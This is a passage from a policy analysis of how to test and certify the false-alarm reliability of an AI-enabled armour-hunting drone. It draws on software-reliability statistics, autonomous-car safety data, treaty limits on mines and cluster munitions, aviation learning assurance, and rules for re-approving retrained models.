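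*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. A retrained model may well be better, but its count of failure-free trials starts at zero unless someone can justify carrying over the old evidence.

Finally, the log of a weapon's tests has to record which kind of mistake occurred, not just a total such as "two errors in 50,000". Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who knew only that a driving monitor had failed with assessors who knew whether it had missed a danger or raised a false alarm. After a single failure, the less informed assessors could conclude that the monitor needed only a thousandth as many extra clean trials as the better informed assessors required. In one version of the better informed analysis, no number of clean trials was enough.

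### Many drones with one model

Drones running the same model share its mistakes, so showing the same 299 tractors to a thousand drones doesn't produce 299,000 independent trials. The repetition may reveal a loose cable or a bad lens, but it provides almost no new evidence about how well the model recognises objects.

Shared mistakes also raise the risk of a massacre, even when the average number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose 100 drones fly over a bus, and the model has a 1% chance of mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle. If their errors are independent, one drone on average will attack. If they all see the bus in the same way, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none attacks and a 1% chance that all 100 do. A limit on the average false-alarm rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

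One possible remedy is to have three models vote and attack only if at least two agree. If each model errs independently with probability p = 1%, the chance that two or more are wrong is about 3p², or 0.03%. Software engineers once had high hopes for this approach. Knight and Leveson had separate programmers write 27 versions of a program, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli used this result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that nobody should simply assume independence.

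Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs developed independently tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. A tractor with a long metal boom, half hidden by a hedge at dusk, is hard for any model to recognise, so if one model gets it wrong, the others are more likely to as well. Three recognition models trained on the same photographs probably share even more errors than Knight and Leveson's programs did.

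Voting may still help, but the Army has to measure by how much. To demonstrate a combined error rate of 0.03%, it would need to test the three models together in about 10,000 trials without an error. Testing each model separately and multiplying the error rates would take far fewer trials, but the result might be badly wrong.

### Three warnings about testing

The best-known results on the limits of testing come from aviation and driverless cars, where the required failure rates are far lower than anyone has proposed for the drone.

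Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing faults along the way doesn't make the method practical, because the last few faults appear so rarely that finding them takes centuries.

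Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if an assessor starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for a time t without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another t without failing. They also describe tests of a command and control system during which engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

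*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. The death rate for American drivers in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

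The armour-hunting drone is much easier to test. If it passes 100 civilian vehicles an hour and wrongly flags one in 1,000 as armour, it makes a mistake every ten hours on average. Butler and Finelli class anything that fails more than once in 1,000 hours as "low reliability", which ordinary testing can measure. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a claim that a weapon will make only one mistake in a billion, but it doesn't justify failing to test whether a weapon makes one in a thousand.

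Proving a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure in each condition, far too many to fly. A computer could run them on stored images. At 22 images per second, the speed of the best landmine detector described earlier, this would take about 38 hours. But it would be hard to find 3 million different, correctly labelled pictures of civilian vehicles for each condition.

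Faster computers have shifted the difficulty elsewhere in the same way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation has made very long tests feasible, but doubts now centre on the simulated environment and the method of judging whether each answer was right. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what testers can prove depends on the system and the evidence available.

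### Prior evidence and 271 million miles

Assessors know something about a weapon before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them use that knowledge. They start with a probability that the system is reliable enough and update it after each trial. If that starting probability is optimistic, it can affect the conclusion more than the trial results do.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, try to limit that danger. They ask the assessor for only one modest statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal", and the lowest realistic failure rate. Many detailed sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

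In one example, driverless cars are designed to cause one-hundredth as many deaths as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death to conclude, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure of 275 million.

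Their formula gives similar proportions for the drone. Suppose the limit is one false alarm per 1,000 civilian vehicles and the developer aimed for one per 10,000. An assessor who was 90% confident that the developer had succeeded would need about 830 clean trials per condition, instead of 2,995. An assessor who was 10% confident would need about 5,700.

So the saving depends on why the assessor is confident. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a car could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional means. The drone has a similar backup for staying inside its search box, but not for telling a tank from a tractor. The Air Force's overconfident recognition program shows why such confidence needs to be checked. Until there is independent evidence about the recognition model, the Army should assume the weak prior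 and plan for more trials than the simple formula requires.

After one death, even the assessor with the strong prior would need 3.9 billion miles under this method to support a fairly strict claim, compared with 243 million under the classical calculation. If the company moves to a new city after 69 million clean miles in the first, and is 99% confident that the second is no more dangerous, it needs another 19 million miles there, or 170 million if it is only 80% confident. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one of the paper's co-authors wrote that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

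Waymo, the robotaxi company, has since reported about 271 million miles without a driver through June 2026, close to RAND's 275 million. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the rates were 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles.

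These results are consistent with Kalra and Paddock, who had said that crashes would be much easier to measure than deaths, and that the real obstacle was proving safety before release. Waymo gathered its evidence city by city, while already operating. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) had enough data after 5.4 million miles to show fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, too few for a meaningful comparison. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

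One company's safety record is also not evidence about another company's software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Outside testers found this without a vast fleet. Bad systems can be detected with little testing, and this is the best practical argument for testing weapons even where nobody can run enough trials to prove that they are excellent.

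Waymo's approach will be hard to apply to weapons. Police, insurers and passengers notice when a taxi crashes, but when a drone destroys itself on a vehicle behind enemy lines, its owners may never learn what the vehicle was. Unarmed drones flown over friendly roads could instead collect millions of checked results, but no enemy would be trying to fool them.

### How low should the limit be?

The analysis so far assumes that a limit has already been chosen. Statistical tests can show whether a drone meets a limit of 1% or 0.1%, but not which limit is acceptable. The obvious bases for choosing one are the performance of the people who would otherwise identify the target, the performance of the weapon that would otherwise attack it, and the law.

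Comparing AI-enabled weapons with people is intuitively appealing, because if a drone mistakes fewer buses for tanks than a trained crew does, insisting on the crew would put more civilians in danger. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly that because human surgeons also make mistakes, even a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* argues that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would allow many deaths that cars only somewhat safer than human drivers could prevent.

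A threshold based on human performance depends on which people are measured, and when. Kalra and Paddock call the human driver "a moving target", because American deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. The average also includes drunk drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites an estimate by the researcher Philip Koopman that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths, about twice the average distance. The drone might be compared with a rested crew in daylight or a frightened one at night. The published comparison of soldiers with Maven left out false alarms, so the Army would have to show people the same vehicles as the drone, in the same conditions, and count their mistakes.

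If people wrongly flag 1% of civilian vehicles and the drone wrongly flags 0.8%, the test would also need more than 12,000 civilian vehicles per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the drone is better, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula. A test of whether the drone is "not much worse" than people would need fewer, but somebody would have to decide how much worse is tolerable.

Comparing the drone with the weapon it replaces is closer to the choice a commander faces. The alternative may be an artillery barrage, which could easily kill more bystanders than an imperfect drone. The Senate bill's exemption for unmonitored weapons relies on such a comparison. But the comparison sets a low standard when the old weapon is a poor one. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because sophisticated technology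 protects its users from the enemy even when it is less safe in itself.

A better weapon may also be used more. If the drone harms half as many civilians per attack as artillery but is cheap enough that an army attacks three times as often, total civilian harm rises by half. The problem is milder for driverless cars, since a safer car won't lead people to drive three times as much. But an army with thousands of cheap drones may well attack targets it would previously have left alone. The comparison should therefore cover a whole campaign, including attacks that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

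The third approach starts from the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take feasible precautions to verify what they are attacking. This protects civilians even when existing weapons and soldiers perform badly. It also focuses on the right quantity, the chance that a flagged vehicle is military. On the road with 20 military vehicles among 1,000, requiring 95% certainty limits the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. More civilian traffic would require a stricter limit.

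The general duty to distinguish doesn't specify a 95% threshold, however, and many lawyers would say that it can't be reduced to any figure. The legality of a particular attack depends on what the commander knew and could reasonably have done beforehand, and on whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. A test result is an average over thousands of vehicles, so it doesn't show whether a particular vehicle is parked outside a hospital, or whether the commander could have waited ten minutes for a clearer view.

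This objection shows that passing a test doesn't make an attack lawful, but a numerical threshold can still help keep bad weapons out of use. Even a conscientious commander can't make the judgement the law requires without some idea of how often the drone confuses buses with tanks. If the measured rate is 10% and the roads are full of buses, the commander can easily judge that the drone shouldn't be used there. The threshold can rule out a weapon or an area of operation, but the commander still has to decide about each remaining attack.

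The most defensible limit would therefore combine the approaches. The drone should do at least as well as both a competent crew and the weapon it replaces. The share of civilian vehicles among those it flags should also stay below a fixed maximum, even if the crew and the replaced weapon both perform poorly. Choosing that maximum is a political decision about acceptable risk, as Littlewood and Strigini said of safety requirements generally, and ministers should make it openly instead of leaving it to a test engineer.

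Developers should also have to do better than the limit where they reasonably can. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, links measurement to the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore thinks software reliability can be measured in some cases but not all, so general standards are unlikely to require it, and teams that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Vehicle recognition is one case where measurement is possible. A developer who could cut false alarms from 0.1% to 0.05% with another month of training on pictures of tractors should not skip that training just because the system passed at 0.1%.

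## What could a certificate promise, and who could issue it?

A certificate could promise that one version of the armour-hunting drone stayed below stated failure rates in tests under listed conditions, but not that it would do so against an enemy who has studied it. Governments have written failure rates into rules for mines and cluster munitions, and the results show how such a promise can go wrong.

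### What the drone's certificate would contain

The entries in this example are invented.

| Entry | Example for the armour-hunting drone |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 4.2, identified by a digital fingerprint, with a named camera and processor and a cut-off of 0.9 |
| Operating envelope | Forest, farmland and towns, by day and night, in summer and winter, except towns on winter nights |
| False alarms | Below 0.1% of civilian vehicles in each condition, with 95% confidence |
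| Misses | Below 20% of armoured vehicles in each condition, with 95% confidence |
| Known failure modes | Flags combine harvesters seen from behind; misses tanks under fresh foliage |
| Conditions of use | Trained crew; flights of up to 30 minutes; no more than 50 civilian vehicles expected for each armoured one |
| Expiry | After two years, or sooner if the model, camera or cut-off changes |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters a single number in the model. The cut-off belongs in the same entry, because a unit that lowered it from 0.9 to 0.7 would change how the weapon behaves without changing the model.

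The certificate includes a traffic limit because heavier traffic raises the civilian share of the vehicles the drone flags. With both error rates at their limits, that share is about 6% when there are 50 civilian vehicles for each armoured one, and 20% when there are 200. If the certificate gave only the error rates, the commander would have to calculate the share, probably under time pressure.

### The argument behind the certificate

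Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power often write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It explains why anyone should trust the test results, which a list of results alone doesn't do.

The drone's case would start from the claim that the drone is acceptably safe to launch in the listed conditions. That claim rests on three smaller ones. Navigation trials under jamming would support the first, that the drone stays inside its search box. Counts of false alarms would support the second, that it rarely flags civilian vehicles there. Records of exercises would support the third, that crews launch it only when traffic is light enough.

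Whoever writes the case also has to justify each step from evidence to claim, such as why 3,000 hired tractors should resemble the tractors in next year's war. If nobody has a good answer, the case should record the doubt, and the authority can respond by narrowing the operating envelope.

An assurance case can also be expensive and still only record what everybody already believed. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Buyers of a new drone may be just as sure that it is safe, even without such a record. The authority could guard against this by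 paying a separate team to argue that the drone is unsafe.

### Mines that have to stop working

The clearest failure rates in the law of weapons are for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. *Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside marked areas.

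The rule is well designed in one respect, because a timer and a dying battery tend to fail for different reasons. That makes the battery a better backup than a monitor that shares the drone's recognition network. The stricter limit applies to both mechanisms together, so a manufacturer can't meet it by testing each one separately and multiplying the results.

But the protocol requires very little proof. It sets no sample size or confidence level and provides for no inspectors. Governments report each year on the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and consult each other if problems arise. To show the one-in-1,000 rate with 95% confidence, a government would have to lay about 3,000 mines and find none working after 120 days, which the protocol does not require.

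Governments could also put off compliance for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect, if they minimised their use of these mines and scattered mines had at least one of the two mechanisms. Belarus cited this clause in a March 2004 declaration, recorded in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. The limits are still in the text, partly because governments can keep them there without publishing any test results. Many states went further in 1997 and banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

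### The Pentagon's 1% rule

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs (submunitions). Those that fail to explode (duds) can kill people for decades. In June 2008 the Pentagon decided that, after 2018, its forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) describes this requirement as "unwaiverable". The requirement would have taken all but a tiny fraction of the American stockpile out of service, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017).

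The rule seems to have had some effect at first. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead because up to 5% of its submunitions were duds. But on 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan issued a memo that removed the deadline, which was 13 months away. Commanders could approve the use of the old weapons, and the Pentagon would keep them until it had enough replacements, but the memo set no date for this.

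The 1% limit remained for new purchases, but a weapon that did not meet it could qualify if its submunitions would disarm or destroy themselves within 15 minutes, as The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know About the US Military’s New Cluster* explains. This was still the latest American policy in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026).

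The Pentagon said that removing the stocks would have created "a critical capability gap", as quoted in Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*. That was probably true. Cluster munitions had provided up to half of the supporting artillery and rocket fire in some cases, and the Pentagon acknowledged in its memo that years of budgets had under-invested in replacements. It had ten years to buy something better before the deadline and didn't, so enforcing the rule would have meant giving up weapons it had planned to fight with. Because the Pentagon had written the rule, it could undo it with a memo.

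Congress wrote a better version into export law. Since December 2009, yearly spending acts have barred transfers of cluster munitions that leave more than 1% unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments", so a good result from one convenient test range is not enough. But in 2023 President Biden approved transfers to Ukraine anyway. Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%* reports the Pentagon's upper bound for the shells it was considering, which was already above the legal limit. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* reports that people who clear such submunitions thought at least 20% was more realistic. A shell with 72 submunitions would leave one or two duds at the Pentagon's rate and at least 14 at the rate the clearers thought realistic.

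### One per cent on the range, ten per cent in Lebanon

The best evidence on why such figures disagree comes from the M85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct mechanism. Experts regarded it as the most reliable of its type, and several governments wanted a treaty that would exempt weapons like it. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared its test results with the unexploded M85s left in southern Lebanon after Israel's 2006 war. In Norwegian tests in 2006, 1.11% failed. At three Lebanese sites with good enough data, the failure rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

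The Norwegian range had hard, open ground, where a submunition nearly always explodes on impact, so the tests rarely triggered the self-destruct mechanism. Without it, the failure rate would have risen only to 1.38%. Testers could make the same mistake with the drone's monitor for unfamiliar vehicles by showing it only vehicles that the recognition model already handles well.

The failure rate rose to 1.47%, above the published average, with the most powerful propellant charge in the tests, which spins the shell fastest and strains the fuzes. The Norwegians also stopped firing for a day in strong wind because the noise interfered with the microphones they were using to count explosions.

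Some manufacturers and governments preferred a different measure, the "hazardous dud rate", which counts only duds with an armed fuze. In an example from King and colleagues, 5,000 submunitions leave 350 duds, 35 of them armed, so the failure rate is 7% but the hazardous dud rate is 0.7%. Germany proposed a 1% limit on hazardous duds in 2007. Norwegian researchers then put 133 unarmed duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling. They expected none to explode, but 32 did. A drone's certificate could hide failures in a similar way, for instance by leaving out false alarms that a crew happened to cancel during the tests.

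A good test score can also make soldiers careless. Human Rights Watch found that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq in 2003 into taking less care with the M85. That is another reason to print a traffic limit next to the drone's false-alarm rate.

The number of duds also depends on the size of the attack. Even a true 1% failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which reissued the M85 study. The notice also rejects claims that any submunition can achieve 1% in combat. The Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* describes a September 2025 contract in which the Pentagon agreed to buy up to $829.1 million worth of a new Israeli-made cluster shell, the XM1208. According to Responsible Statecraft, contractors say that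 under 1% of the shell's submunitions fail in testing conditions, but weapons analysts are sceptical.

### A treaty that counts and weighs

The negotiators of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions had the M85 findings and rejected a reliability threshold. *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an introduction to the treaty by the New Zealand military judge Riordan, explains that the treaty's definition takes no account of how often a weapon fails. It exempts a narrow group of weapons based on their design. An exempt munition must have fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than 4 kilograms, be built to detect and engage a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation feature.

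An inspector can check most of these conditions by opening the weapon and weighing its parts, and the result does not vary from country to country. The XM1208 carries nine submunitions, which is under the limit, but it would probably fail the single-target condition because the Army wants it for hitting "imprecisely located enemies within an area".

The exemption also has a weakness that matters for AI. A submunition must be designed to detect a single target, but the treaty doesn't limit how often it picks the wrong one. A sensor that regularly confused buses with tanks could still qualify. Design rules suit features like flight time and self-destruct mechanisms, and the drone should be subject to some, but they can't replace a measured false-alarm rate.

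The treaty has lasted better than the Pentagon's rule, though mostly among states willing to give up these weapons. It had 111 parties in 2025, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). In March of that year Lithuania became the first state to leave, citing advances in the technology in its notice of withdrawal. Mines Action Canada counts 18 countries that still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and none is a party.

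### What civil aviation has tried

Civil aviation has the most experience of certifying software whose failure can kill people. Engineers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and test every requirement. They also measure how much of the code the tests run. For the most critical software, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

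These methods work badly for a trained model. Engineers can't trace any one of its millions of numbers to a requirement, because nobody chose that number for a reason. Code coverage also becomes almost meaningless. A neural network's program consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with few branches, so a single photograph of a tractor can exercise nearly all of the code while revealing almost nothing about how the model treats other tractors.

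The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed what it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that their data represents those conditions. They then test the trained model on separate data. Finally, they check that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's own computer. That last step would matter for the drone because developers often compress a model to fit a cheap chip, and compression can change the errors it makes.

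Aviation's AI rules were still unfinished in early 2026. EASA's consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI ran from November 2025 into February 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, were still drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its first version focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The drone's model would fit that description, but a general-purpose language model that advises commanders would be much harder to fit into it.

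Weapon certifiers could borrow aviation's method, but their certificates would not justify the same level of trust. The armour-hunting drone has enemies who want it to fail and may disguise their vehicles, whereas nobody disguises a runway to fool a landing aid. A pilot can often take over when a landing aid makes an error, but the drone may have no link to a human. After an airliner crashes, investigators recover the wreckage and publish what they find, while the drone destroys much of the evidence when it attacks.

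### Benchmarks for weaponisation

In *The LLM Mirage* (January 2026), Gupta and Reddie propose putting testing at the centre of AI export policy. They object that American controls judge a system's danger mainly by the computing power behind it. Ukrainian forces already use small models with millions of parameters on modest chips, far below any such threshold. Gupta and Reddie would instead ask whether someone intends to use an AI system to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or whether the system has an immediate capability to do so.

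Independent evaluators would measure that capability with benchmarks that specify the data, scoring, test conditions and hardware. One military benchmark might measure how well a model finds targets when its sensors are degraded. Chip makers would have to lend new hardware for testing before they could export it, and companies with large proprietary datasets would supply samples. Researchers would try to build the most capable systems they could from this hardware and data. If they achieved a dangerous capability on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds immediately.

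Gupta and Reddie propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, design the tests and that a secure national computing facility run them. The evaluators would be independent of the companies and would publish how the benchmarks work, along with overall results. Independent researchers and civil society groups would help govern the system.

This would be better than counting chips, but it measures danger rather than reliability, which is what a certificate measures. A drone that recognises tanks through smoke and jamming would be a candidate for export controls and also a good purchase for the Army. The same test could serve both purposes, but evaluators would need to guard against companies that might understate a system's abilities to get an export licence or overstate them to win a military contract.

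The proposal contains no thresholds. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which withdrew AI export rules in 2025, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. Evaluators there could be independent of the companies but still under pressure to help them sell. Gupta and Reddie accept that developers may optimise for the benchmarks, and that central testing could become a bottleneck that favours those with privileged access.

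### Who should sign the certificate?

The Army knows best how it would use the drone, and it has the ranges and the crews. But it also wants the drone to pass, which can affect the reported results even if no one falsifies anything. The British defence ministry, for example, had a trial result showing a 2.3% dud rate for cluster munitions. It combined this with a 0.74% result from acceptance tests of the ammunition and told campaigners in 2006 that the rate was 1.9%.

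An independent military test office can see secret data and doesn't have to defend the purchase. The Pentagon's operational test office is the obvious American candidate, but it reports on weapons and cannot veto them. To issue certificates, it would need the power to refuse one and far more than the 46 staff Hegseth left it with. Congress would also have to protect its budget, or a defence secretary could respond to an unwelcome refusal by cutting the office again.

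An outside auditor might bring expertise that the military lacks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that armed forces around the world have expressed concern about their shortage of AI specialists. But few people understand both machine learning and weapons, and many of those who do work for the manufacturers. Independent firms can also fail to scrutinise the work properly, a failing for which Haddon-Cave criticised the outside adviser on the Nimrod's safety case. If governments use auditors, a public body should choose and pay them, so that the manufacturer can't look for a lenient one.

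An allied body would have less to lose from a bad result. Norway tested the M85, published its findings and suspended use of its own stock. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that governments run the tests with their own staff while a consortium coordinates audits. They think states could agree on shared standards without revealing sensitive details of their weapons.

However, one country's test results may not apply to an ally. Norway's guns could fire the M85's shells at up to 791 metres per second. British, Israeli, German and Swiss guns had longer barrels and could reach 930 metres per second, which puts more stress on the submunitions, so the Norwegian failure rate probably understated theirs. A drone certified with one army's camera or radio link would need similar caution if another army used it.

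The independent test office is the best choice to sign the certificate, but the other bodies would do part of the work. The Army would propose the operating envelope and hand over the model. An ally with different terrain would repeat some of the tests using images the developer had never seen. Outside experts with security clearance would look for flaws in the assurance case before the test office signed.

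Whoever signs the certificate should also replace some of the withheld test images for each application, so that developers can't tune a model to them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained on many landscapes, including tropical ones, may get worse in the tropics if developers repeatedly adjust it to pass tests in temperate Europe.

Secrecy justifies classifying only part of the certificate. An enemy who knew the drone's miss rate for tanks under netting would use more netting, so that figure belongs in a classified annex for the test office, the commanders and a few legislators. The false-alarm rate for tractors and buses would be much less useful to an enemy. The public part should give that rate for the worst condition as well as the average, the number of civilian vehicles in the trials, and the kinds of terrain those vehicles were in. Without those details, the public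 could not tell what kind of ground the rate came from, as with the Pentagon's 2.35% figure.

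## When does a change to the weapon require new approval?

The armour-hunting drone's certificate covers Model 4.2, one camera and a list of conditions, all of which can change within weeks in a war. Repeating the full trials after every change would leave soldiers flying with an outdated model, but if the trials were never repeated, the certificate would soon describe a weapon that nobody was using. An army can avoid both problems by testing every update quickly and requiring full approval only for changes that widen what the drone may attack or make the old test results useless.

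### Weeks at the front, months on the range

By June 2026, Russian forces were painting vehicles with vivid stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a vehicle look unlike the images the drone's AI model was trained on. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The Russians would then need a new pattern. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* reports that they have already tried black-and-white swirls.

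The other side can also change the sensor. Paint does not affect thermal cameras, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. But a thermal image of a tractor looks different from a colour photograph of one, so the error rate measured with the old camera is a poor guide to the error rate with the new one.

Missions change as well. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Ukrainian units swap parts to turn the same small drone into a bomber, a scout, a radio relay or a weapon that crashes into its target.

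Samuel Bendett, a drone expert quoted by the Washington think tank CEPA, concluded that both sides were developing new drones and new defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko estimated the cycle at a few months, and occasionally a few weeks. Oleksandr Yakovenko, who founded the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries, said in 2026 that Ukrainian firms update their products weekly, while European firms take three to five years to certify even minor upgrades. Yakovenko has a commercial interest in that comparison because his company sells drones. All these estimates cover radios and airframes as well as recognition models.

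A formal test programme can't keep up with even the slowest of these cycles. The armour-hunting drone is approved for summer and winter, so testers who repeated every live trial would have to wait about six months for the other season, which is long enough for 13 two-week cycles.

Delaying approval of a change can keep a more effective weapon out of use. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine raised its drones' odds of hitting a target three- or four-fold by retraining publicly available models on its own combat data. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who studies these programmes, says in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* that Ukraine's small, specialised models are cheap and easy to update. Such models will have many versions, and somebody has to check each one.

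### What a small retraining can break

Suppose the drone's developers respond to striped armour by adding 3,000 pictures of striped tanks to the training data, and all the pictures were taken on farmland on summer days. Retraining changes numbers throughout the network, including those it uses in other conditions. The new version, Model 4.3, finds far more striped tanks, but it has also learned to treat bold light and dark bands as a sign of armour. On winter days in a forest, the low sun casts the shadows of tree trunks across the road. A timber lorry driving through them is covered in similar bands, so Model 4.3 could mistake it for a tank.

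Suppose Model 4.2 was tested on 10,000 civilian vehicles in winter forests and scored 8 of them above the 0.9 cut-off and another 40 between 0.87 and 0.9. If retraining adds just 0.03 to those scores, Model 4.3 will flag 48 vehicles. The false-alarm rate will rise from 0.08% to 0.48%, nearly five times the certified limit of 0.1%. Developers who tested the update only on summer farmland would miss this increase and see only an improvement.

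These figures are invented, but the effect occurred in the STORE tests, where extra training on drone footage made a detector worse on ground-level images.

### What the directive counts as a change

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires two senior approvals. An approved weapon must be reviewed again and receive both approvals again if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of the earlier approval.

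Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the directive doesn't define "substantial" or say how often the military should re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. They are right, but the reference to scope also makes the need for new approval depend on how officials worded the first one. An approval for "attacking armoured vehicles in Europe" would cover almost any retraining, whereas one that named Model 4.2 would cover none. Outsiders can't tell which kind officials write, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

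The rule is much clearer when a modification makes a weapon autonomous: the modified weapon needs the senior review. For example, if a soldier currently has to pick each tank on a screen, a software update that let the drone pick tanks itself would require the review, even though the drone would look the same.

The directive treats testing separately from senior approval. After the first operational tests, any change requires "appropriate" testing to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes how a system operates. So the Army would have to test Model 4.3 even if no under secretary reviewed it, but the operational test office would decide how thoroughly.

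Texts by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons refer to modifications with a significant effect on target selection. This is a better trigger for new approval than the size of the change, because a tiny adjustment to the model can affect target selection more than a complete rewrite of the map display. But nobody can know how large the effect is without running the new version, so the trigger works only if the army already tests every update.

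A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision should extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs drones to them. That would close a gap, but updates to software used at headquarters could then require senior review too. Without a clear definition of a "substantial" change, officials would either be overwhelmed by requests or approve them with little scrutiny.

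### Approving changes in advance

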